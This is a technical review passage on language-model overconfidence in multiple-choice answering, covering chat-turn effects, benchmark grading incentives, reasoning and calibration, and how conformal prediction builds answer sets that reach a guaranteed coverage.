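The chat format also affects the confidence a model assigns to an answer it is given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one option filled in as the answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. In one version the answer was in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it was in the user's message. The researchers tested all four options this way, so most of the answers in the assistant's turn were wrong.

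The models were more confident in answers in the assistant's turn than in answers in the user's turn. The difference averaged 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from a verbal scale running from "very low" to "very high". It was 16 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true" as the measure of confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points depending on the method. If the models tended to flatter the user, they would have been more confident in the answers in the user's turn.

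Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's. Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't remove it. The wording of the prompt also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", which may account for some of the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answers itself, but it hadn't chosen most of them.

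### Whether grading by accuracy is to blame

Kalai and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which concerns how the field grades its models. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".
2. Under such grading, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstention.
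3. Developers train and select models to score well on these benchmarks.
4. Post-training therefore favours models that guess over models that admit uncertainty.

The first premise is true of nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. These nine, which include MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The second premise follows from arithmetic. The model described earlier, which knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test, scores 70% by guessing the rest but would score only 60% by abstaining. The argument depends most on the third premise, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how strongly benchmark scores shape training. The premise is still plausible, since developers compete on these scores.

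As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. With $t = 0.9$, a mistake loses nine points. Over 100 questions, the guessing model makes 30 mistakes and falls to −200 points, while the abstaining model still scores 60. A newer paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again blames the use of accuracy as a headline metric.

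Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is about when a model answers, not how confident it says it is. On a benchmark that counts only right answers, a model that correctly answers A gets the same point even if it adds that it is only 30% sure. Most of the overconfidence figures in the previous section also come from tests in which the model could not abstain, so an unwillingness to say "I don't know" can't have produced them. According to the summary of a talk by Vempala (2025), also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys calibration, but this is a stronger claim than the argument establishes.

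The objection doesn't fully rule out the grading account, because accuracy-only rewards can raise confidence in another way. When training samples the model's answers and rewards the correct ones, it rewards sharpening, as the step from 0.52 to 0.60 shows, and so raises token probabilities. Graders may also count a hedged reply as no answer, which would reward confident wording. Neither effect directly inflates the percentages models state as their confidence. The biased reward models that Leng and colleagues found explain that inflation better, and imitation of how people write about their own certainty may contribute.

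### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the probability of the final letter means. Suppose a model works through a question ten times. Six chains of reasoning end in A and four in B, and by the end of each chain the conclusion is so plain that the model gives its letter a probability of 0.99. For a question $x$ and chains of reasoning $r$, the overall probability of A is

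$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(A \mid x, r) = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 \approx 0.60$$

When a model reasons before it answers, a user who runs it once sees only the probability of the final letter given that chain of reasoning, which may be 0.99 whichever letter comes out. This probability leaves out the uncertainty about which chain the model will produce. The share of chains that end in each letter includes that uncertainty.

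Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, used MMLU to measure the effect. Seven models answered each question directly and then again after reasoning step by step. The table gives the ECE of their token probabilities, first for all questions and then for those where the model chose the same letter both times.

| Model | All, direct | All, after reasoning | Same letter, direct | Same letter, after reasoning |
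|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

In the last two columns, the answer letter stays the same, so accuracy can't change and the higher ECE for all seven models must come from confidence alone. Over all questions, ECE fell for the two GPT models, most likely because reasoning corrected enough of their mistakes to offset the extra confidence.

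Confidence also rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, though confidence in right answers had less room to rise. Even bad reasoning can raise confidence. One model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). It wrongly reasoned that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, but still chose slow heartbeat, which was the correct answer. Its confidence in that answer was about 10 points higher than without the reasoning.

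Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters each with ordinary chat models from the same families, using six question sets. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence they used. The tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set is probably a copying error. Without the Qwen3 comparisons, the count would be 27 of 30, nearly the same proportion.

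Better accuracy doesn't explain the result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the chat version (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246). Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer and a confidence. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on in the reasoning models, but not in the chat models. It became clearly worse when the researchers removed the passages in which a model considers alternatives or goes back on a step. Some overconfidence remained, and one of the reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

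Fu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the final letter, while Yoon and colleagues asked the model for its confidence. When asked, a model can take into account that it has just written "but it could also be B". *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared several measures on the same questions, using models that answer questions about images. It scored each measure's discrimination on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. One measure was agreement among ten answers drawn per question. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with and without a prompt to reason.

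| Question set | Token probability, direct | Token probability, after reasoning | Agreement, direct | Agreement, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| General knowledge about images | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Expert-level questions | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Reasoning made token probability a worse guide to which answers were correct on all four sets, but it made agreement a better guide on three. The exception was pet-breed recognition, where reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy. So reasoning can harm discrimination as well as calibration.

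To find out why token probability had a lower ranking score after written reasoning, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the model's upcoming answer in its reasoning on the general knowledge set, then recomputed the token probability of that answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost the 0.50 reached without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Most of the drop on this set therefore came from the model having already written its answer down. The length of the reasoning does not explain the drop, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

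This explains Fu and colleagues' findings well, but it supports Yoon and colleagues' findings less. Welch and colleagues also asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. When they prompted the model to reason, this measure improved on two sets and worsened on two. It was worse on all four in a version trained to reason. The probability of "yes" differs from a stated percentage, and questions about images may differ from questions in text, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Agreement between answers looks like the safest measure for a model that reasons first, but it requires ten answers instead of one and can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

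### Components that raise stated confidence

Two studies from 2026 looked inside small models for the source of high stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two models with 3 billion parameters answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced wrong answers that the model had rated highly with the right ones and traced which parts of the network changed the rating, concentrating on cases where it fell sharply. A small group of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the change, and largely the same components appeared across three question sets.

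Weakening the ten most important components improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions without options, the ECE of the Llama model fell from 0.570 to 0.020. On MMLU the ECE fell less, from 0.171 to 0.074 for the Llama model and from 0.281 to 0.188 for the Qwen model. A milder setting on PopQA left the ECE at 0.063 but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the stronger setting probably made the model's confidence somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve to questions with known answers and leaves the network unchanged, lowered the ECE on the same questions to 0.008.

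A control experiment suggests that these components don't respond to correctness at all. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the Qwen model answered "architect", but the right answer is "politician". Across many such questions, replacing the model's answer with an unrelated phrase of similar length, like "board game", lowered the internal measure of confidence as much as replacing it with the right answer. The rating seems to depend on whether the answer is the one the model would have given. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that confidence is higher for answers in the assistant's turn.

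*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on short puzzles. In one example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the text rules out only one, so the model should say that the pencil "might" be in the blue box. The model expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its certainty from 1 to 5.

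The model appeared to express certainty by default, while its expressions of uncertainty depended on a small set of internal features. Suppressing twenty of these features removed all hedging from answers that had hedged correctly. Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 answers with overconfident wording and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings. Training a model to hedge in its wording may therefore do little to correct its numerical ratings. Both studies examined only small, post-trained models, so they do not show whether post-training created these mechanisms or strengthened ones already in the base model.

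## How conformal prediction builds a set that contains the right answer

The remedies described so far, such as retraining reward models or weakening parts of a network, try to make a model's confidence more accurate. Conformal prediction leaves the model and its confidence unchanged. It uses questions with known answers to find how low the model's probability for the right option sometimes falls. On a new question, it keeps every option whose probability is at least that high.

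*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. The original version refits the model for every possible answer to every new question, which would be far too slow for a language model. Split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002, needs only a trained model and a sample of questions that were not used to train it.

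### The procedure

The user first picks an error level α, say 0.1 if the set may miss the right answer to one question in ten, and collects $n$ calibration questions. Despite the name, these questions do not calibrate the model's confidence. They only set a threshold, in four steps:

1. Fix a nonconformity score before looking at the calibration questions. The usual score for option $y$ of question $x$ is one minus its probability, $s(x,y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$.
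2. Compute the score of the right answer to each calibration question, $S_i = s(x_i, y_i)$.
3. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the $k$-th as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, set the threshold to infinity.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold:

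$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat q \,\}$$

The second step looks only at the right answer, so it makes no difference which option the model would have chosen.

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), Kumar, Lu and colleagues applied this procedure to Meta's LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU. They computed the softmax over the four answer letters, averaged the result over ten prompts, and used half of each subject's questions for calibration. At an error level of 0.1, coverage was close to 90% in every subject. The sets were larger in hard subjects, such as formal logic and college chemistry, than in easy ones, such as marketing.

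### An example with 19 calibration questions

Suppose a user has 19 calibration questions and the right answers have these (invented) scores, already sorted:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.78, 0.88, 0.92, 0.98

With α = 0.1, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.92. An option therefore stays in the set if its score is at most 0.92, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 8%.

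On a question about which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, the model might give carbon dioxide 97% and three other gases 1% each. The set then contains only carbon dioxide. On the nitrogen question from the first section, the model gave lightning 74%, air pollution 16%, condensation 6% and cellular respiration 4%, and the set contains lightning and air pollution. If the probabilities had been 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the set would have contained all four options.

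A stricter error level raises the threshold, and with it the number of options:

| Error level | $k$ | Threshold | Lowest probability kept | Set for the nitrogen question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.78 | 22% | Lightning |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.92 | 8% | Lightning, air pollution |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.98 | 2% | All four options |
| 0.04 | 20 | Infinite | 0% | All four options |

In the last row, every question gets all four options, however confident the model is. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this happens whenever α is below $1/(n+1)$. With 19 calibration questions, that threshold is 5%, so the sets must include every option to guarantee an error rate of 4%.

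The same sets can be built without a threshold. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, describe a version that treats each option as a hypothesis and computes a p-value for it:

$$\text{p-value}(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : S_i \ge s(x,y) \,\}}{n+1}$$

An option stays in the set if its p-value is above α. Lightning has a score of 0.26, and nine of the 19 calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is 10/20, or 0.5. Air pollution has a p-value of 0.2, and the other two options have 0.1 each. Each p-value reflects how often a right answer fits its question as badly as that option does or worse, not the probability that the option is right. With p-values, the user can change α at any time, but has to keep all the calibration scores.

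### Why the guarantee holds

The set contains the right answer to a new question exactly when that answer's score, $S_{n+1}$, is at or below the threshold. The user can work out how often this will happen, even though computing $S_{n+1}$ itself requires knowing the right answer.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 19 calibration questions, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st (lowest) to 20th (highest). It exceeds the threshold only if at least 18 calibration scores are lower, which puts it in 19th or 20th place. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

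In general, let $R$ be the rank of $S_{n+1}$ among all $n+1$ scores, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal. If $S_{n+1}$ is at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score, at most $k-1$ calibration scores are lower, so $R$ is at most $k$. The converse holds too. Since every rank has the same probability, $1/(n+1)$,

$$P\bigl(y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\bigr) = P(R \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

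The last step holds because $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.

The formula for $k$ has a "+1" because the proof ranks the new score together with the calibration scores. With ten calibration questions and a 90% target, the new score is one of eleven, and the formula gives $k = 10$ and a coverage of 91%. The 9th smallest score would be too low a cutoff. Nine of the ten calibration answers are at or below it, but the chance that the new score ranks among the lowest nine of eleven is only 82%.

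Tied scores can only raise coverage, because an option exactly at the threshold stays in the set. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. Campos and colleagues state this limit for all exchangeable data, but Angelopoulos and colleagues add the probability of a tie to it. A language model whose stated confidence is always a multiple of five will produce many ties, so its sets may be larger than the target requires.

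Every rank is equally likely because the questions are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The score must also treat all the questions alike, which is why the first step fixes it in advance. If a researcher picked the prompt that worked best on the calibration questions, those questions would tend to have lower scores than new ones, and the threshold would be too low. The same could happen if the model had memorised the calibration questions during training.

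The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so the guarantee would hold even if the scores had nothing to do with the questions. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) mentions this extreme case. Suppose every option gets a random score between 0 and 1. With many calibration questions, the threshold will be about 0.9, so each option has a 90% chance of staying in the set. Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the average set contains 3.6 of the four options. A model's quality therefore affects the size of the sets rather than their coverage.

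### Coverage and calibration

Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, separately at each confidence level, so a model can be well calibrated at 60% and badly miscalibrated at 95%. Coverage is measured over all questions together, by comparing a target rate with how often the set contains the right answer, regardless of the probability the model gives that answer.

A perfectly calibrated model can still produce sets that contain every option. The steady model invented in the first section is right on 70% of questions and gives every chosen answer 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it gives the other three options 10% each, the right answer has a score of 0.3 on 70% of questions and 0.9 on the rest. The threshold must then be 0.9 to reach 90% coverage, and no option scores higher than that, so the set always contains all four.

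The inflated model assigns its answer a probability of 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, and its ECE is 31 points. Suppose that when it is right, the other options share the remaining 10% equally, and that when it is wrong, the right option gets 15% and the other two options get 2.5% each. The threshold is then 0.85. The sets contain one option when the model is right and two when it is wrong, an average of 1.3, which makes them far more useful than the perfectly calibrated model's sets.

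This result depends on how the inflated model splits its remaining probability among the options it didn't choose. If the right option got only 3% when the model was wrong, and the other two got 8.5% each, the threshold would rise to 0.97. Every option with at least 3% would stay, so every set would contain all four options. The model's accuracy, ECE and AUROC wouldn't change, because they depend only on the chosen answer and the model's confidence in it. Set size also depends on how the model ranks the other options.

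Kumar and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B's ECE ranged from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing, yet marketing was one of the subjects with the smallest sets. High accuracy probably explains this, because the right answer to an easy question usually has a high probability, even if that probability is somewhat off. The researchers also point out that the coverage had a formal guarantee but the low ECE values did not.

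### Overconfidence that leaves the sets unchanged

Some kinds of overconfidence don't affect prediction sets. Suppose a second model ranks options as the one in the nitrogen example does, but inflates every percentage by taking its square root. It gives lightning 86%, air pollution 40%, condensation 24% and cellular respiration 20%. The percentages a model states can add up to more than 100%, and these add up to 170%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found even higher totals when they asked about each option separately.

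The inflation changes the probabilities on the calibration questions in the same way, so the probability of the right answer that set the threshold rises from 8% to 28%. Lightning and air pollution are above 28% and the other two options are below it, so the set is the same as before.

The reason is that conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores. Let $h$ be any strictly increasing function. If $h$ is applied to every score, the $k$-th smallest calibration score changes from $\hat q$ to $h(\hat q)$, and

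$$h\bigl(s(x,y)\bigr) \le h(\hat q) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s(x,y) \le \hat q$$

*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) states this claim as a theorem for every function that never decreases, which is slightly too general. A function with a flat stretch can give the same value to the threshold and to a score just above it, and the set then includes the option with that score.

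Rounding has this effect, which matters for models after reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of sharpening, training with a weak penalty turned probabilities of 60% and 70% into values above 99.99%. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common, and each has options A and B. A is right 60% of the time on the first kind and 70% on the second. For 80% coverage, sets built from the original probabilities contain both options for the first kind and only A for the second.

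After training, B's probability is about 0.003% on the first kind and less than a millionth of a percent on the second. The order is unchanged, so the sets don't change. But if the software rounds probabilities to four decimal places, B gets 0.0000 on both kinds, the threshold becomes 1.0000, and every set contains both options. The rounding removes information in the model's probabilities that would have allowed smaller sets.

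Overconfidence in token probabilities can rarely be this harmless when there are four options. The probabilities must add up to 100% both before and after the distortion. With three or more options, the only increasing functions that preserve this total for every possible split are straight lines that pull all probabilities towards an equal share, which lowers the model's confidence. So no single function can make a four-option model overconfident on every question, and the distortion must depend partly on the question. How much it changes the sets depends mainly on what happens when the model is wrong.

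### What confident errors cost

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. It assigns about 98% probability to the answer it chooses, whether or not that answer is right. When it is right, the other options get 1%, 0.7% and 0.3%. When it is wrong, the right option gets only about 0.1%.

With α = 0.1, the sets can miss the right answer on up to 10 of every 100 questions. The model is wrong on 20, so the sets must include the right answer on at least 10 of those. This requires a threshold near 0.999, which keeps every option with a probability of at least about 0.1%. The sets then meet the coverage target, but they contain all four options even on the questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 98%.

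If the model had given the right option a probability of 15% whenever it was wrong, a threshold of 0.85 would have been enough, and the sets would have contained a single option on every question the model got right. Both versions of the model have the same accuracy, so the larger sets come from how little probability the right option gets when the model makes a mistake.

The share of mistakes that the sets have to make up for depends on the error level. If the model is wrong on a share $e$ of the questions, and the sets always contain its chosen answer, that share is

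$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{e}$$

when $e$ is larger than α. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, it is a half at α = 0.1 and three quarters at α = 0.05. A model that is wrong only 8% of the time can reach 90% coverage without making up for any mistakes, so its confident errors don't enlarge the sets. The user has simply agreed to accept them.

When a model makes fewer errors than the user allows, some sets can be empty because the threshold can fall below the score of the most probable option. With four options, this requires a threshold below 0.75, since the most probable option always has a probability of at least 25%. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) reports that empty sets are common only when the error level is higher than necessary, and therefore compares score functions at error levels below the model's own error rate.

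*From Debate to Decision* (2026) shows directly how confident errors can enlarge the sets. Several models debated questions with ten options each, and the sets were built from their combined probability for each option. As the debate went on, the models agreed more and the probability of the majority answer rose. On the few questions where they were confidently wrong, the right answer's score approached 1. At a very strict error level, the threshold rounded to 1.00 by the third round, and the average set grew to 4.03 options. At error levels of 0.05 and 0.10, these few mistakes didn't determine the threshold. This fits the formula above, because confident errors enlarge the sets only when they are more common than the user allows.

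Extreme confidence doesn't always make sets large, however. If the 80% model gave its right answers 99.99% probability, the other three options would share 0.01%. All three would fall below the 0.1% cut-off, so the set would contain only the right answer whenever the model was right. Sets become large when, on questions the model gets wrong, it gives the right answer no more probability than it gives the wrong options on questions it gets right.

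A better score can recover some of the lost precision. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' own probabilities with those of a small network trained on the models' internal states and questions with known answers. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the sets were up to two to four times smaller than with the original probabilities, while coverage generally stayed near the target. The paper describes the original probabilities as often overconfident, but only a better ranking of the options makes sets smaller. The small network may have improved the ranking as well as correcting the overconfidence, because it was trained on right answers.

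### Temperature scaling as a comparison

Temperature scaling, which the first section introduced, is a more direct attempt to correct overconfidence. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature $T$ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Developers choose $T$ using questions with known answers, usually by minimising the ECE or the log loss. For an overconfident model, the best $T$ is normally above 1. A $T$ above 1 lowers the probability of the chosen answer without changing which answer is chosen, so accuracy stays the same.

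With two options, the formula depends only on the option's own probability, because the other option has whatever is left:

$$p(T) = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

This function is strictly increasing in $p$, so temperature scaling leaves every prediction set unchanged. But with four options, the split of the remaining probability also matters. The table shows what happens to three options at $T = 2$. The calibration question in the middle row sets the threshold before and after scaling.

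| Question | All four probabilities | Option followed, before | Option followed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new question | 91%, 7%, 1%, 1% | 7% | 18.7% |
| Calibration question | 80%, 8%, 8%, 4% | 8% | 17.0% |
| Second new question | 31%, 30%, 30%, 9% | 9% | 15.4% |

Before scaling, an option needs a probability of at least 8% to stay in the set. The set for the first new question contains one option, and the set for the second contains all four. After scaling, the threshold is 17.0%, and the first set grows to two options while the second shrinks to three. When one option dominates, the denominator is small, so scaling raises the probabilities of the other options more than it would on a question where the model is undecided.

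The effect may be small in practice. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested six combinations of image classifier and data set, with between 10 and 1,000 possible labels. The classifier was overconfident in all six, and the fitted temperatures ranged from 1.02 to 1.80. The table gives the average number of labels per set at α = 0.1, with one minus the probability as the score.

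| Data set and classifier | Fitted temperature | Accuracy | Set size before | Set size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.227 | 78.3% | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.024 | 74.4% | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.524 | 80.9% | 1.62 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.469 | 76.1% | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.761 | 94.6% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 1.802 | 95.3% | 0.91 | 0.93 |

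Coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target both before and after scaling. The average sizes below 1 for CIFAR-10 mean that some sets were empty, which is expected when a classifier is right about 95% of the time and the user asks for only 90% coverage. So correcting the confidence of these classifiers made almost no difference to their sets. Calibration can have a much larger effect with scores that add up the probabilities of several options, and *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) also found that it typically enlarged the sets built from them.

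Dabah and Tirer also prove that temperature can affect coverage only on questions the model gets wrong. As long as no set is empty, each one contains the most probable option at any temperature, so it covers the right answer whenever that option is right. When that option is wrong, changing the temperature may move the right answer into or out of the set. So the sets, too, depend on how the model ranks the right answer when it makes a mistake.

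Temperature scaling has no guarantee comparable to coverage. It adjusts confidence with a single number, the temperature, which can't correct every pattern of errors. In the first section's example, a model was right on 80% of the answers it gave with 60% confidence and on 75% of those it gave with 95% confidence. This model needs its 60% confidence raised and its 95% confidence lowered, but a temperature above 1 would lower both and one below 1 would raise both.

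Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, studied outcomes with two possible values, such as whether a chosen answer is right. They show that a correction can guarantee, for any model and any data, that calibration error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows only if the corrected confidence takes at most countably many values. Methods whose output can vary continuously therefore can't guarantee this. These include temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fit a smooth curve with a few parameters.

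### Whether "calibration remedy" is the right name

Histogram binning is a simple method that does guarantee better calibration. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and replaces the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. In the example above, it would turn 60% into 80% and 95% into 75%. With 100 answers in a group, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees that the observed share is within 14 percentage points of the group's long-run accuracy in at least 95% of samples. Larger groups reduce this margin, but all answers in a group get the same confidence, so having fewer groups means fewer distinctions between answers.

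Campos and colleagues describe another option, Venn–Abers predictors, a close relative of conformal prediction. These produce one probability distribution for each possible answer and guarantee that one of them is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which. If the distributions are close together, the user still learns roughly what a calibrated confidence would be.

Conformal prediction leaves the model's confidence unchanged. A model that gives its answers 95% confidence but is right on 75% of them will still do so after the user has computed a threshold. Boman therefore calls conformal prediction an "alternative to model calibration". Dabah and Tirer treat calibration and conformal prediction as complementary and recommend running them separately, with one temperature for the confidence that users see and another for building the sets.

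Someone who has to act on an answer can compare a calibrated probability directly with the threshold from the first section. If an unnoticed mistake is ten times as bad as a check, that rule was to act without checking only when confidence is above 90%. But a prediction set doesn't show how credible each of its options is, as Hullman and colleagues point out. The set for the nitrogen question would be lightning and air pollution whether the model gave them 74% and 16% or 46% and 44%.

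The 90% coverage is an average over all sets, so an individual set can have a lower or higher chance of containing the right answer. Suppose half the sets contain only one option, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half contain all four options, so they always include the right answer. Coverage is 90%, but a person who acted on every one-option set would be wrong one time in five. Under the first section's rule, that person should have checked all of those answers.

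Conformal prediction controls how often the sets miss the right answer, on average over all questions, however overconfident the model is. It does not correct the model's probabilities, so "calibration remedy" is a misleading name for it. When the model makes many confident mistakes, the sets that meet the guarantee are too large to be of much help.

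## Which confidence score to use, and how large the sets become

Any nonconformity score gives the promised coverage, so the reason to prefer one over another is that it produces smaller sets. A score is worth using only if its sets are clearly smaller than those from a random score, which contain 3.6 of four options on average at 90% coverage.

### Several scores for the same question

The score used so far, one minus the option's probability, is called LAC ("least ambiguous set-valued classifier"). If the model's probabilities were the true ones, no other score would give smaller sets on average at the same coverage. Adding an option with a probability of 30% would make a set one option larger and raise its chance of containing the right answer by 30 percentage points, whatever the question. To reach 90% coverage with the fewest options, one would therefore include the most probable options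 across all questions, down to a single cut-off, as LAC does.

The drawback is that LAC may cover easy questions too often and hard ones too rarely. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) try to even this out by adding up probabilities, starting from the most probable option. If $\rho(x,y)$ is the total probability of the options ranked above $y$, the score is

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) = \rho(x,y) + u\,p(y \mid x)$$

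where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Some versions leave out the randomness and set $u$ to 1. With true probabilities, a threshold of about 0.9 would then give each question a set with roughly a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for low-ranked options, whose small probabilities are often unreliable:

$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y) = s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\ \text{rank}(y) - k_{\text{reg}}\bigr)$$

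The user chooses the size of the penalty, $\lambda$, and the number of ranks that escape it, $k_{\text{reg}}$.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, each option's share of repeated sampled answers can replace them. The table shows all these scores for the nitrogen question. RAPS uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k_{\text{reg}} = 1$, and the last column is based on 20 hypothetical samples, with 15 answering lightning, three air pollution and two condensation.

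| Option | Probability | LAC | APS, $u=1$ | APS, $u=0.5$ | RAPS, $u=0.5$ | Sampling frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 74% | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Air pollution | 16% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Condensation | 6% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Cellular respiration | 4% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.00 |

Every score ranks a question's four options in the same order, but the scores differ in how they compare options from different questions, which can greatly change the sets. On the photosynthesis question, the model gave carbon dioxide 97%. Carbon dioxide therefore has a LAC score of 0.03, but its APS score with $u = 1$ is 0.97. That is higher than the APS score of condensation on the nitrogen question, so a threshold high enough to keep carbon dioxide would also keep three of the four nitrogen options. Without the random part, then,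 APS can produce large sets because a model is confident and right. Randomness reduces the problem (with $u = 0.5$, carbon dioxide scores 0.49), but it can also give the same question a different set each time.

RAPS comes from image classification, where there may be a thousand labels and a long tail of improbable ones. With four options, there are few such labels to exclude. A very large penalty would also make the score depend almost entirely on rank. Nearly all sets would then have about the same size, so their size would no longer help identify hard questions.

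### LLaMA-13B and the random benchmark

In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models and found none from before 2023. Kumar and colleagues published their LLaMA-13B study, one of the first, in 2023. They used LAC and averaged the results over 100 random splits of each subject's questions. When they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, coverage sometimes fell. The table compares some of their average set sizes with those from a random score.

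| Subject | Options per set, 90% target | Options per set, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Random score | 3.6 | 3.2 |

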